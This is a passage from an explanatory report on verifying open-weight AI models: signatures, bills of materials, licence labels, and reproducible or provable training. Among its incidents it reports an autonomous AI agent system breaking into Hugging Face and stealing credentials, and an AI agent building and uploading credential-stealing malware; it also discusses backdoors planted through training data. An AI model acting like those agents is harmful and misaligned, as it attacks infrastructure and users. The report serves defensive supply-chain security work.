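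### An honest quantization

Suppose a volunteer quantizes B to run on laptops and publishes the result as B-4bit. With a rounding step of 0.1, for example, the weights 0.12, −0.47 and 0.63 become the whole numbers 1, −5 and 6. Even if B-4bit behaves much like B, its weight files have different hashes. So if the volunteer copies the laboratory's model.sig into the new folder, verification will fail, as it did for the attacker.

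The laboratory's signature therefore can't be used to judge B-4bit. It can't show that the volunteer worked carefully, and its failure to verify is no evidence that the volunteer did anything wrong. The same is true of F and of any merge. Most people who use open-weight models want a version that somebody has adapted, so signatures on base models alone leave a lot of use uncovered.

Adapters are an exception, because they don't change the base model's files. A user can check B against the laboratory's signature and the adapter against the modifier's, unless the modifier has merged the two into a single model.

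B-4bit needs its own signature and a reference to B to be useful to anyone who wants to check it. OMS makes the signature easy. The reference is harder because the present format allows only one predicate per file, and the predicate for a model signature doesn't state which model this one was derived from. The volunteer can work around this by putting a bill of materials in the folder before signing. It would name B as the ancestor and include the hashes of B's files. Since the software signs every file in the folder, the new signature would cover the bill of materials too.

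A careful user could then work backwards from B-4bit. The volunteer's signature shows that the volunteer approved both B-4bit and the record that names B. The hashes in the record identify one exact release of B, and the laboratory's signature shows that this release is authentic. The only step without cryptographic support is the conversion of B into B-4bit. The user has to trust the volunteer's account of it unless they can repeat the conversion and get the same files.

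OpenSSF plans to handle this better in version 2. Maruseac gives almost this case as an example, a signed statement that "model B is produced from quantization of a model A". At present, he says, a model that has been changed many times could end up with a few weight files and dozens of signature and attestation files. The working group wants to combine them in one file. It first considered a document with one signed claim per line, but a modifier who wanted to hide B could delete the line that mentions it, and the remaining claims would still verify. As of July 2026, the group had not settled on a format.

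Maruseac also hopes to load such claims into GUAC, another OpenSSF project, which builds a searchable graph of software dependencies. A search for B's descendants would then find B-4bit, but still not Q.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files are, byte for byte, the ones that the holder of a particular key or account approved. It doesn't show that the model is safe, that its description is true or that its maker had the right to publish it.

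Safety is the hardest to judge by other means, because inspecting the weights reveals little and even the publisher may not know that something is wrong. Maruseac mentions cases of interns sabotaging one another's training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. If a laboratory released a model trained from such a checkpoint, its software would hash and sign the sabotaged weights like any others. Verification would correctly succeed, because nobody had changed the files since the laboratory approved them. Catching the sabotage would require records from before signing, such as attestations made during training.

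A false sentence in F's model card is still false after the company signs it. But the signature makes the claim harder to disown later, because the company can't plausibly say that somebody else inserted it.

A valid signature also doesn't show that B's licence allowed the company to publish F, because verification doesn't include checking the licence. The company could publish F in breach of the licence, sign it and pass every check. If the laboratory complained, the signature would help to show who had published F.

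### Account names that change hands

A signature can identify a model's publisher separately from the name on a web page. On Hugging Face, developers request a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name, and many write this path directly into their programs. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then upload a different model at the old path, and every program that still requested that path would receive the new model.

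Deleting an account normally causes downloads to fail, which gives users some warning. They get no warning if the author first moved the models to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old path to the new one. Programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update them. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model without interruption.

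Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing their own code. Deploying it gave them access to the environment where the platform ran the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared, and it blocks their deployment.

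Signatures would help here because someone who takes over an abandoned account name does not get the former owner's signing key. A program would reject the replacement, but only if the Author signed the original and the program requires that author's signature.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend a different precaution, requesting a specific revision of a model instead of the newest one. This requires no cooperation from the model's author, and it gives a developer who already knows of a good revision much the same protection as a signature. It helps less when the author publishes an update, because the developer then has to decide whether the new revision is genuine. A signature from the same key is good evidence that it is.

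Login identities can lapse as well. If the laboratory signs as release@lab.example and later lets the domain expire, whoever registers the domain next can receive mail at that address and may be able to sign in as the laboratory. When the laboratory closes, someone would have to tell the people who run programs that accept signatures from that address to stop accepting them.

Attackers don't always need the exact name. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, under the account openai. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy by the account Open-OSS, which reproduced the model card almost word for word and added a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads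 in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the download count.

Open-OSS could have signed its copy, and the signature would have been valid. Users would have detected the fraud only if they had checked the signature against OpenAI's signing identity, obtained from somewhere other than the model page. The attackers wrote that page, so if a user had copied the expected signer from it, the malware would have passed verification.

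### An intrusion at the hub

In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, took credentials, spread to several internal groups of machines and gained access to some internal datasets. OpenAI (2026) has since described the role its models played, including that of an internal research prototype.

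Hugging Face reported finding "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on the site). The company had good reason to look carefully, and nobody has shown that tampering occurred. But such a finding depends on which logs and machines the investigators examined. Dubach similarly notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised release of the company's software packages doesn't prove that the intruder was unable to make one.

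Users of an unsigned model had little to rely on besides the hub's investigation, unless they had kept an older copy or its hashes. If the publisher had signed the model before July, anyone could run the verification command and find out within minutes whether the files had changed. Controlling the hub's servers would not have helped the intruder forge the publisher's signature, provided that the publisher kept its signing key or account separate from Hugging Face. This is probably the best practical argument for publishers signing their own models. If a hub signs models for uploaders, an intruder at the hub may be able to sign them too.

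A publisher who downloaded its model from the hub in August, after the intrusion, and signed that copy would have approved any change the intruder had made. It would need to sign a copy that had never left its control, or at least compare the downloaded copy with that one before signing.

### Malicious from the start

Verification detects changes to a model that was once trustworthy, but many malicious uploads were malicious from the start. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what appeared to be a small, fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the software security company JFrog found that the files contained a program for stealing credentials and no real weights. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malicious model. Hours later the same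 account, under a different name, published a second one, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

If the agent had signed these models, the signatures would have correctly shown that the files came from whoever uploaded them and had not changed since. The person directing the agent has not been identified. A signature would have given investigators a key or an email address to follow up, which might have helped identify that person if they had been careless. Carelessness is possible, since the agent exposed its own passwords during testing, but a careful attacker will create a new key or account for each upload.

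A publisher can also make a model more dangerous after people have started using it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two came from one account, which had hidden a program inside the model files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account updated its models on 26 November so that their replies would include a command to run the program. Copies from before that date contained the program but nothing to trigger it, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of victims.

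If that account had signed both versions with the same key, a user who checked the signatures would have correctly confirmed that the update came from the same publisher as the original. Signing lets users extend their trust in a publisher to its updates, but here the publisher could not be trusted. Five models out of more than three million is a small number, though the scan could count only the kinds of attack it could recognise.

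New identities are also easy to create. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a separate campaign that month, in which JFrog found 175 Hugging Face accounts hosting 3,501 malicious pages, mostly advertisements for fake game software. Most of the accounts dated from the previous year, but the attackers had created all the pages on a single day. A user who trusted older accounts would have trusted most of these, and each could have had its own valid signing key.

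## How many released models have usable records?

In the largest study of AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for released models, Erfan and colleagues generated the records themselves from the information on each model's Hugging Face page, rather than collecting them from publishers. Their results therefore show how well publishers document their models, not how many publishers have adopted AIBOMs.

One study started with a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3%. It ran each through OWASP's AIBOM Generator, which turns a model's page into a CycloneDX record and scores the record's completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31. Half the records scored between 50.90 and 58.10, and the best scored 68.70.

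### Where the 54 points come from

Most of the points in the mean score of 54 have little to do with what the publisher wrote, so the score doesn't mean the typical record is about half complete.

The generator sorts fields into five categories, each with a weight wᵢ. A category earns its weight multiplied by the share of its fields that are present, and the tool multiplies the total by a penalty factor P:

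score = P × Σ wᵢ × (fields presentᵢ / fields expectedᵢ)

A record with five or more "important" fields missing loses 5%. It loses a further 10% or 20% if "critical" fields are missing, depending on how many are missing. The table below applies the formula to the mean coverage in each category and to the lowest coverage of any record.

| Category | Weight | Mean coverage | Points | Lowest coverage | Points |
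|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 | 71.5% | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 | 6% | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.0 | | 49.1 |
| Total after a 5% penalty | | | 54.2 | | 46.6 |

The 54.2 is close to the reported mean, which suggests that nearly every record lost the 5%. The 46.6 matches the lowest score in the study, so even the worst-documented model received about 86% of the average score.

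The required fields account for 20 of these points. The tool writes all of them itself: the format's name and version, a serial number and the record's version. Most of the other points come from fields such as the model's name, supplier, web address and download location. Every repository on the hub has these, even if its owner has documented nothing. The description field counts as present in 99.99% of records, but only 211 (0.22%) have a meaningful description instead of placeholder text.

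On average, then, fewer than eight points depend on what else the tool could find. Some of those come from technical settings too. The two commonest entries in the model-card category are the type of tokenizer (62%) and the size of its vocabulary (59%), which say nothing about a model's origin or limits. The fields that a cautious user would look for are much less common:

| Field | Records that contain it | Share |
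|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters | 24,884 | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.8% |
| Energy consumption | 19 | 0.02% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0% |

Only 6,373 records (6.5% of the sample) had a licence, a dataset and a paper, while 18,667 had none of the three.

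The study's list of fields has no entry for the base model, so the pseudonymous modifier who made Q would apparently lose no points for leaving out F and B. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score were quantized or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A modifier can copy a good model card along with the weights, so a high score may reflect the original developer's work.

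The other 97% of the hub is probably worse documented, but researchers disagree about how much worse. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues found model cards for about two-thirds of all models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reported that over 60% had no card. Both cannot be right if they used the same definition of a card. One may have counted nearly empty or automatically generated pages that the other left out.

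### What the tool missed

Erfan and colleagues' records contain no intended uses or performance figures for any of 97,940 popular models. It is hard to believe that none of these models states its intended use, and an earlier study suggests that the tool missed some of the information. That study, *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025), presented another program that turns Hugging Face pages into CycloneDX records. In a test on 312 models, drawn at random from the 1,643 with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes, the program found use cases for 24.7% and performance figures for 13.1%.

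The models in ALOHA's sample were more popular, but the extraction methods also differed. ALOHA reads the text of the model card as well as its metadata, and its developers had studied the section headings in the cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models. Hugging Face's template recommends the heading "Uses", which appeared in 699 of those cards, while "Usage" appeared in 1,189. A program that recognises only "Uses" would miss most of these sections.

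D'Avino and colleagues also read the cards by hand to find out why fields were empty. For 1,141 of the 1,470 missing entries (78%), the card did not contain the information. Another 317 (22%) were in a part of the card that the program had not searched, and 12 were on pages that required the reader to accept conditions first. Most of the missing descriptions, however, were on the card but in the wrong place. Better software could therefore recover perhaps a fifth of the missing entries, but somebody would have to ask the publisher for the rest.

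### How many publishers issue AIBOMs?

None of these studies counted the repositories where a publisher had supplied its own AIBOM. The closest figure is from an undated counter on the OWASP generator's web page, which shows 3,085 AIBOMs generated with the tool. The counter evidently excludes the 97,940 that Erfan and colleagues generated by running the software themselves.

We can learn little about publishers even from the figure of 3,085, because anyone can enter any model's name and download the result without changing the model's page. A customer might reasonably use the tool this way to check a supplier, but the next customer will have to do it again.

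SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (November 2024) described adoption as slow and many existing AIBOMs as incomplete or inaccurate. It attributed these problems to gaps in developers' knowledge and the complexity of AI systems. The tools have improved since then. OWASP adopted the generator as a project, and its *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) announced work on better extraction, stricter field checks and a handbook. These changes make records easier to produce, though stricter checks would probably also lower the scores of existing documentation.

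### Are the declared datasets real?

Completed fields in a model's record may still be inaccurate. For training data, there is plenty of evidence on how often publishers name a dataset, but very little on whether they name the right one.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.1% of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 declared a training dataset in their metadata. It also cites an earlier figure of about 14% from *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024). Both figures are far below the 39% in Erfan and colleagues' sample, probably in large part because that sample excludes models that hardly anyone downloads.

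Popularity is only part of the explanation. In ALOHA's sample of well-liked models, only 28% named a dataset. Developers of the best-known models may have more to lose by naming their datasets, because they have competitors and attract lawsuits.

Jewitt and colleagues looked up 12,514 different dataset names declared on model pages and matched 10,193 of them to datasets on Hugging Face. A person or program couldn't use the other 19% to find datasets on the hub. Those names may be misspelled, or the datasets may be deleted, private or stored elsewhere.

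A successful match shows only that the dataset exists. If the company had listed a public dataset in F's record instead of its support tickets, the name would still have matched. Finding the error would require evidence from the training, which none of these studies had.

### Licences lost along the way

Licences are easier to audit because a researcher can compare a model's licence label with the files in its folder and with the licences of whatever it was built from.

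Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the files of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences allow almost any use, but anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the models, 171 (4.2%) contained the full licence text, and only 132 (3.2%) contained both the text and a notice naming the copyright holder. Among GitHub applications that used such models, 74.2% had both.

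Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. The researchers checked 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, and seven had both items. They suggest that the site's design is partly responsible. Publishers there choose a licence by filling in a metadata field, while GitHub users conventionally add a licence file.

The legal consequences are uncertain. Jewitt and colleagues warn that without these documents a model may fall back under ordinary copyright, so that only the owner may use it, though they say they are not lawyers. An owner who had labelled a model Apache-2.0 might struggle to persuade a court that nobody had permission to use it. The practical problem is more certain. A developer who wants to credit the copyright holder, as the licence requires, often can't find out who that is.

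An AIBOM generated from these pages would hide the problem, because it would repeat whatever licence was on the label and the entry would count towards completeness. SPDX's separate field for a concluded licence could help, but only if somebody examined the files before filling it in.

Licences also change from one stage to the next. Suppose the company had trained F on a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, and then released F under Apache-2.0. Each label would look normal by itself. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched for such conflicts using a program with rules for almost 200 licence clauses. It flagged 17.5% of 79,667 links from a dataset to a model, and 35.5% of 362,424 links from a model to an application. Most of the flagged applications had a permissive licence but used a model under an AI-specific licence, which often restricts how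 people may use the model.

The 35.5% needs care, because it depends heavily on the rules. The researchers also ran the same links through two other sets of compatibility rules, with these results:

| Links flagged as conflicts | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | EU rules | Rules from an earlier academic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

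Jewitt and colleagues argue that the other rules miss conflicts because they were written for ordinary software, before AI licences became common. That criticism is fair, but their own figure may be too high, because they identify applications by finding Python code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name. Such code can fetch the model at run time without the application containing a copy, and it isn't obvious that terms about passing on copies then apply. There is strong evidence that restrictions disappear from the labels, but it is much less clear how often this breaches a licence.

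Most of the conflicts would be easy to fix. According to the researchers, choosing a different licence for the application would resolve 86.4% of those at the last stage. But if the model was trained on data that its developer had no right to use commercially, the application's developer would have to find another model.

When a derivative's licence differs from its base model's, it is usually more permissive. Laufer and colleagues arranged the licences in an order such that 84% of the changes go from an earlier licence to a later one. The licence for Google's Gemma models comes first, and seven of the first eight are commercial or otherwise restrictive. Wrong labels on derivatives will therefore overstate users' freedom more often than they understate it.

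### Base models that nobody names

In the August 2025 data, 29.6% of models declared a base model, about four times as many as declared a dataset. This may be partly because people who modify a model always know which one they started from, and naming it rarely reveals a secret.

Some of the other 70% have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch. Without knowing how many, nobody can use the 29.6% figure to calculate what share of derivatives fail to name their parent.

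Some publishers name the base model in the text of the model card, where a program that reads only metadata won't find it. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) measured how much this text reveals, using 2,055 test cases, nearly all fine-tuned models, from a benchmark for tracing a model's parent. Each card's metadata block had been removed, but picking the first model name in the remaining text still gave the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 44% for a trained system that ignored the text.

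AIBOM generators could use the same method to fill in missing parents. They would sometimes be wrong, since a card may mention another model only to compare results, so the record should mark these parents as guessed by a program. The 54% is also probably too high for the hub as a whole, because a benchmark needs known answers and so favours models whose parents are already on record. The method would find nothing for Q, because whoever modified it mentioned neither F nor B.

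### Replacing declarations with measurements

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory concluded from their own attempts that asking publishers for more information was the wrong approach. They began with an AIBOM in ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. Filling it in by hand took too much work to do at scale, and many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify.

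They then tried it on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that was unpublished or unverified. Others went to the wrong people, because the staff who run a model don't control its training data and its developers don't control the servers. The researchers recommended that each answer give its source and a level of confidence, and that "Undisclosed by publisher" be an acceptable answer. This would at least help readers tell whether the publisher hadn't disclosed a fact or someone had forgotten to record it.

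Their eventual replacement, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), has 41 fields, and software fills many of them by testing the model. For example, the scanner refuses to load file formats that can contain executable code and records what it blocked, rather than asking the publisher whether a file is safe to open. In a trial on a quantized version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, it blocked one file in an unsafe format and another in which the researchers had altered a single byte. Other tests run the model and look for signs that it has hidden triggers or was trained on particular data. The researchers treat those results as reasons to investigate further, not as certification.

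For security, this improves on a questionnaire because a customer can repeat the scan and relies less on the publisher's honesty. But the trial covered one model, and the scanner's designers ran it. Scanning also reveals less about a model's history than about its safety. The scanner caught the altered byte because somebody had supplied the correct hash for comparison. A scan could show that all of Q's files are safe and intact without showing that Q descends from F. People still have to supply the facts about who made a model, from what and under which licence.

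### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA is the clearest example of large-scale signing. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company says that it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format, and that it is the first major model hub to do so. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users can list them from the command line.

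NVIDIA could realistically aim for complete coverage because it publishes the models, runs the catalogue and made signing a step in its own release procedure, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else. A hub with millions of models uploaded by other people can't do the same without asking every uploader to cooperate.

The badge also means less than users might assume. NVIDIA's example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, but users verify signatures in the catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check would confirm only that NVIDIA had approved those files, not that they match what Meta released, although NVIDIA has every reason to have checked that they do.

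The available evidence for Hugging Face is older. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software. Hugging Face let users sign Git commits, which are entries in a repository's history of changes, but it had no stated policy on signing. The researchers knew of no event there that might have encouraged signing. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, had required signatures since 2005.

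A signed commit is also less useful to a downloader than a signature in the OpenSSF format, because the commit's signature is stored in the repository's history, which most people don't download with the model. Someone who gets the folder from a colleague or another site has no signature to check.

Git commits give some idea of how often people sign software when signing is optional. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits and found that 17.59% were signed. Nearly all the signatures used PGP, a 1990s system in which signers manage their own long-lived keys. Certificate-based signatures, including Sigstore's, made up 0.02% of signed commits. Developers have had years to adopt commit signing and most commits are still unsigned, so it would be surprising if voluntary signing spread quickly among hobbyists who upload models.

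Verification is harder to measure than signing. Anyone can count the signatures on a public site, but users check them on their own computers, where neither the hub nor the publisher can see the result. NVIDIA tells customers to install a program, download the model and its signature, fetch the certificate and run one command, but it does not report how many do. Because users download the signature separately from the model, NVIDIA could compare the two download counts. That would give a rough upper limit on the share of downloads that are verified, since some people will download a signature and never check it.

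## If training cannot be repeated exactly, can a claim about it be checked afterwards?

The company's record says that it made F by fine-tuning B on support tickets. Software developers can check a similar claim about a program with a reproducible build. The developer publishes the source code and exact build instructions, so anyone can build the program again and compare its hash with that of the published version. If the hashes match, the published program came from that source code.

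Checking F the same way would mean repeating the fine-tuning and comparing the new weight files with the published ones. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls such exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem", and some recent results support that view. But for nearly every model on a hub today, the check would fail or could not be started.

### Why a rebuilt model doesn't match

Building a program usually takes minutes or hours, while training a large model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that audited models by retraining them would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Cost matters less for F, because fine-tuning it on a few thousand tickets might take only an afternoon. But the tickets are private, so only people the company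 trusts with them could try to repeat the training.

Even with the money and the data, the weights would probably come out slightly different, because computers round numbers and the order of the rounding affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

In the first line, each 0.4 is too small to change the total by itself. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 using 32-bit numbers and round the sum to 16 bits. The result is 23.390625 or 23.375, depending on the order of addition.

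Models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each long sum among thousands of parallel units. Different GPUs split it differently, which can slightly change the result. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so these differences grow. Srivastava and her co-authors trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, the same random seed and the available "deterministic" settings, and still got different weights. Changing the number of GPUs alone can alter a model's results, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

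A hash comparison is useless here. An honest company whose auditor owned a different GPU would fail it just as a dishonest one would.

### How far exact repetition has come

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic training from reproducible training, which people often confuse. Training is deterministic if the same machine gives the same result every time. It is reproducible, in the paper's stricter sense, if different kinds of hardware also give that result, bit for bit.

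*DASH* (2026) describes determinism as increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce the throughput of attention, a central part of a language model's computation, by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling recovers some of this loss by making the backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast. For running models, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the throughput lost to determinism fell from about 61.5% to about 34% as engineers improved the software, and that the same work has since led to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. These gains help developers debug their own systems, but an outside auditor would still need matching hardware.

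Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed that requirement for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order on every machine. Where machines handle extremely small numbers differently, it makes them all use the least capable machine's method. It computes each random number from a seed and a position, and it fixes the order of the training data regardless of how many GPUs share the work. One consumer machine can therefore replay a step that 48 GPUs ran together and get identical weights.

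Gensyn published the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to certify individual steps. The run used 400 billion tokens (pieces of text), at about 4.7 million per step for most of it, or roughly 85,000 steps. Undeclared data in a step will go unnoticed if nobody replays that step.

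Exact reproducibility made training much slower. Without hashing, the reproducible software ran 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on the full cluster and 6.8 times slower on a single node. The real run also hashed after every step, which reduced the cluster's speed to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch's 1.136 million. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained its model on about a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and the Gensyn model does worse on benchmarks.

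The developer made all of these measurements itself, and the arithmetic library is proprietary. An earlier paper from the same company, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), reported a lower overhead for the library, about 60% for a Llama model of similar size. The later comparison used newer GPUs and a version of PyTorch compiled for speed, so its baseline was probably much faster, which may explain the difference.

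A full replay would show that no undeclared data entered the training run, but not that the declared data were harmless. If the published dataset contained examples that planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), every auditor who replayed the training would reproduce it.

### Proof-of-learning: repeat a sample and allow some error

Most developers won't accept training that is five times slower. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a check that needs less computation and tolerates small differences when training is repeated. They mainly wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it.

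During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps and logs the settings, which data went into each step, and hashes of those data. Saving checkpoints is normal practice, so this adds little work. A verifier who later receives the log does the following:

1. Checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come from a model with its own proof.
2. Measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each pass over the data. Honest steps tend to be small, so a forger's shortcuts are likely to be among the large ones.
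3. Loads the checkpoint before each chosen move, repeats the k steps with the logged data, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

If W is the developer's checkpoint and W′ is the verifier's version of it, the segment passes when

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. The verifier sets δ above the error that honest repetition produces and below the distance between two models trained independently.

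Jia and colleagues measured how closely the training of a small image classifier could be repeated. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating the whole run gave an error of about 0.95, even with the same starting weights and data order. PyTorch's deterministic settings only reduced this to 0.57. The verifier therefore checks short segments of training instead of repeating the whole run.

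The first item on the list is harder to satisfy for derivatives. F starts from B's weights, which are not random, so the company's proof is incomplete unless the laboratory also kept one for B. Without this requirement, someone could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that its original weights were a lucky random initialization. Every model in a lineage therefore needs its own proof, and if one developer kept no log, the proofs for all later models in that lineage are incomplete.

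The scheme does not cover merging and quantization because they involve no training steps to log. Both usually take little compute, so a verifier who had the parent models and the settings could repeat them. Q's modifier has disclosed neither the parents nor the settings.

### What fits inside the tolerance

Suppose honestly repeating a training step gives errors of up to 0.001, and the verifier sets the tolerance δ at 0.01 to allow for GPUs it hasn't tested. A false step with an error of 0.005 would pass, although its error is five times the largest honest one. The test measures only the distance between two results, so it can't distinguish rounding from deception. A tighter tolerance leaves less room for deception but increases the risk of rejecting an honest developer with unusual hardware.

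Researchers soon exploited this kind of weakness. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that forgers could produce false proofs that passed verification. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes this among several results in which forging a proof took little effort, and it lists a robust version of proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem. A lasting fix may require a better mathematical understanding of training.

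Data forging, in which a developer trains on one dataset but presents a log that names another, is more serious for provenance. If it worked, the developer could "prove" that it had never used a particular customer's messages when it had. Thudi and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, such forgeries exist for any tolerance above zero.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied that the known forgeries are much less convincing in practice. For several types of model, they compared the errors from honestly repeating training with the errors that existing forgeries leave. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who had measured the honest errors and set the threshold δ just above them would therefore catch those forgeries.

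Baluta and colleagues had argued for accepting no error. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware and software. That was a fair objection at the time, but arithmetic of the kind Gensyn uses would largely remove it and would add the same overhead as Gensyn's.

A tolerance of zero would rule out the known forgeries. Suliman and colleagues suspect that, even for simple models, it may be computationally infeasible to find different but valid training data that produce exactly the same update. This is a conjecture, and they call for more research on better attacks.

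*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead assumes that people cheat only when it pays. This assumption suits a market in which people earn money for computing and might cut corners. It fits less well when a developer wants to hide a dataset and may be willing to spend more than honest training would have cost. The scheme also builds the trainer's identity into the random seed, so a thief can't present somebody else's proof as their own.

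### Proof-of-training-data: was it really this dataset?

Proof-of-learning only has to defeat forgers who use less compute than the original training run. Choi and colleagues also aimed to defeat forgers with larger compute budgets, and focused on verifying which data the model was trained on. Their verifier receives the full training data, the code and settings, and the series of checkpoints. It can re-run segments of the training and apply two new tests.

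One test makes the order of training depend on the content of the data. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes into a random seed, and uses the seed to choose the starting weights and the order of training. Changing one character in one item would completely change the order. If the developer later fabricates a more acceptable dataset, the order it produces won't fit the existing checkpoints.

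The other test relies on a habit of models: they briefly predict text better just after training on it. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts something. For an item d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

If the model's loss is 3.2 on text it has never seen and 3.0 on a passage from the tenth segment of training, its memorization of that passage is 0.2. This figure should jump at the checkpoint right after the tenth segment and then fade. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't train on that passage when the developer says it did.

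The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests cost 1.3% as much as the original training, although re-running suspicious segments costs extra. They tried the tests mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion tokens of training text, with these results:

| False claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Made-up checkpoints between real ones | The memorization pattern is missing |
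| Two separate training runs presented as one | The weights jump, and the model has no memory of earlier data |
| Data listed but not used | The memorization test flags the segment, even with 5% of its data missing |
| A lot of undeclared data | The memorization test notices nothing, but re-running the right segment reveals it |
| A little undeclared data in a few segments | Missed |
| A small direct edit to the weights | Missed |

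The last three rows have a common cause. A verifier can test whether a model has memorized the items on the developer's list, but can't test for items nobody has mentioned. So "we trained F on these tickets" is much easier to check than "we trained F on nothing else", and the second claim is usually the one that matters for safety or copyright. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations that small.

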